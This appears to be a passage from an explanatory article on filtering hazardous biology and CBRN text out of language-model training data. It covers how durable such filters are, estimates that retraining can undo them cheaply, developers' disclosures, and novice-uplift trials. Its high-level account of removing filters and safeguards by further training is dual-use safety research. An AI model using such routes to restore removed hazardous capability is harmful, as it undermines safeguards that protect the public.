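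Token filtering was also harder to undo than document filtering. Rathi and Radford compared both with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. They trained each model further on medical text until it matched the unfiltered one. Undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

Earlier work had suggested that a model that has seen little of a subject is harder to teach to refuse questions about it. Here, the result depended on the kind of filter. After refusal training, models trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on document-filtered text refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

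Medicine is probably easier to filter out than dual-use biology, because it is broad, with its own vocabulary and plenty of text to learn from. The filtered models could tell medical tokens from others but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to answer questions on one and refuse the other. Even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this lowered performance generally, though a large enough model may still learn the neighbouring subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

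### A full version for trusted users

A filtered model lacks the removed knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers. Rathi and Radford suggest that the developer of a closed model could offer the public the filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. They found that most of the filter's effect arises early in training, and conclude that a developer could produce the fully capable version fairly efficiently by training the filtered model on the removed text.

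Another method produces both the public version and the full version from one training run. The developer steers the sensitive knowledge into a small part of the model's weights during training, then deletes that part to make the public version. Anthropic, which has worked on this method, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. Offering separate versions still depends on checking carefully who can be trusted with the full version and on preventing its theft.

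If a developer can cheaply restore knowledge that filtering removed, an attacker may be able to as well. Rathi and Radford expect this to remain quite expensive for attackers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports a less reassuring result for models that learn to predict protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data lowered performance on viral proteins and left performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. The filter's effect grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. But further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, even with the largest model.

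The same team estimates that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, although *Deep Ignorance* reports that most of the gap survived the further training it tested. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. For hazardous material, collecting that text may well be harder than the training, and someone who could do it would presumably need the model less.

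### What developers say they filter

In the most detailed company account, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested a filter at Anthropic meant to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one with the filter and one without.

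Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP, the test suite that includes WMDP-Bio, from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. The team calls this a 33% reduction because the margin over chance shrank by a third. Scores on MMLU, code and prose did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that does well on these questions.

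Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can do well in a test and still fail on real training data. They compared six ways of detecting harmful text, using test documents written by a language model. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. But when they used it to double-check the choices of a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. The smaller classifier worked better alone. In their experiments, an overly aggressive filter hurt chemistry and biology most.

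OpenAI has disclosed less detail, but about more models. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company filtered CBRN material out of the training data, but that most effective safety work happens after pretraining because filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports filtering certain CBRN data for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filters for gpt-oss and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Filtering matters more for gpt-oss than for GPT-4o because users who download a model can remove its other safeguards.

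Halving the text on a topic works as a crude quota. If a quality classifier had doubled the share of some kind of biology, as the DCLM classifier did for science in WebOrganizer's corpus, halving would restore the original share. If the classifier had raised the share by a factor of 3.8, as the FineWeb-Edu classifier did for science, the share after halving would still be almost twice the original.

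Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they left out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* lists Evo 2, which trained without the genomes of a large class of viruses, and ESM3-open, which trained without many viral proteins. Outsiders cannot check much about general language models. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the large companies "are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything", which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright.

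### For and against removing dual-use biology

Advocates of filtering mostly have open-weight models in mind, because users can remove safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering can also be undone, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that this takes orders of magnitude more training than undoing those later safeguards. Rathi and Radford would also use filtering in closed models, as one safeguard among several, because people keep finding ways past refusals and classifiers.

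Opponents of filtering argue that the benefits of biomedical knowledge outweigh its risks, because doctors, students and researchers who want help with biology far outnumber people who want to cause harm. They also argue that a narrow filter leaves most of the dangerous ability in place, while one broad enough to remove it makes the model much less useful for science. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how precisely developers can target harmful information. Their own filter left the model with two-thirds of its margin over chance on tests of hazardous knowledge, which is consistent with the concern about narrow filters. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* caused a much larger drop with little loss on general tests, but it also removed many harmless documents.

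Opponents also point out that a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt supplied the information. Rathi and Radford answer that a filtered model would have to reason at length about the subject, which gives the classifiers monitoring it much more to detect. This argument holds only while a company monitors the model, so it doesn't apply when other people run the model on their own computers.

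The disagreement over filtering hazardous text from training data is sharpest for open-weight models. A company that serves a closed model can screen requests and grant exceptions to biologists, so it gains less from filtering, and filtering could drive away scientific customers. An open-weight developer has to make one decision for all users. Both sides also need to know how much a model's knowledge helps someone do harmful work.

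### What novices gained from a model's help

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together stood in for a longer virology procedure.

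The main outcome was whether people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce (P = 0.759).

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the real rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, P = 0.059), and more of them reached the step in question at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a small loss, no effect and more than a doubling.

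The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate. It also can't show what filtering would change, because it didn't compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. OpenAI may already have filtered the training data for some of its models in the trial. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone do the work probably conveys manual skill better than text does, and filtering a language model's training data wouldn't change that.

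Novices gained much more on written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no model on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. Only ten participants did the written and multiple-choice tests, everybody knew whether they had a model, and a few found some of the questions online. These flaws are unlikely to explain all of the gap, given its size.

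Novices now seem able to get written knowledge easily from a model, but laboratory skill much less easily. A pretraining filter reduces a model's written knowledge, so it would take away help that novices did receive, though that help wasn't enough to get most of them through the laboratory tasks. People with laboratory training might gain more from the same knowledge, but neither study tested them with a model.

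Developers' risk ratings from 2025 suggest more concern than the trial's main result does. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to produce CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind warned that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach its critical level within months, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent a higher risk rating as a precaution. Participants in the trial had access to Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 models.

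The ratings and the trial can both be right. A developer that cannot rule out serious help has not shown that the help exists, and the trial's upper limit of 2.62 doesn't rule it out either. Developers rate their own models, partly on the basis of small studies. Earlier studies of this kind had eight to ten participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and stronger ones have replaced them.
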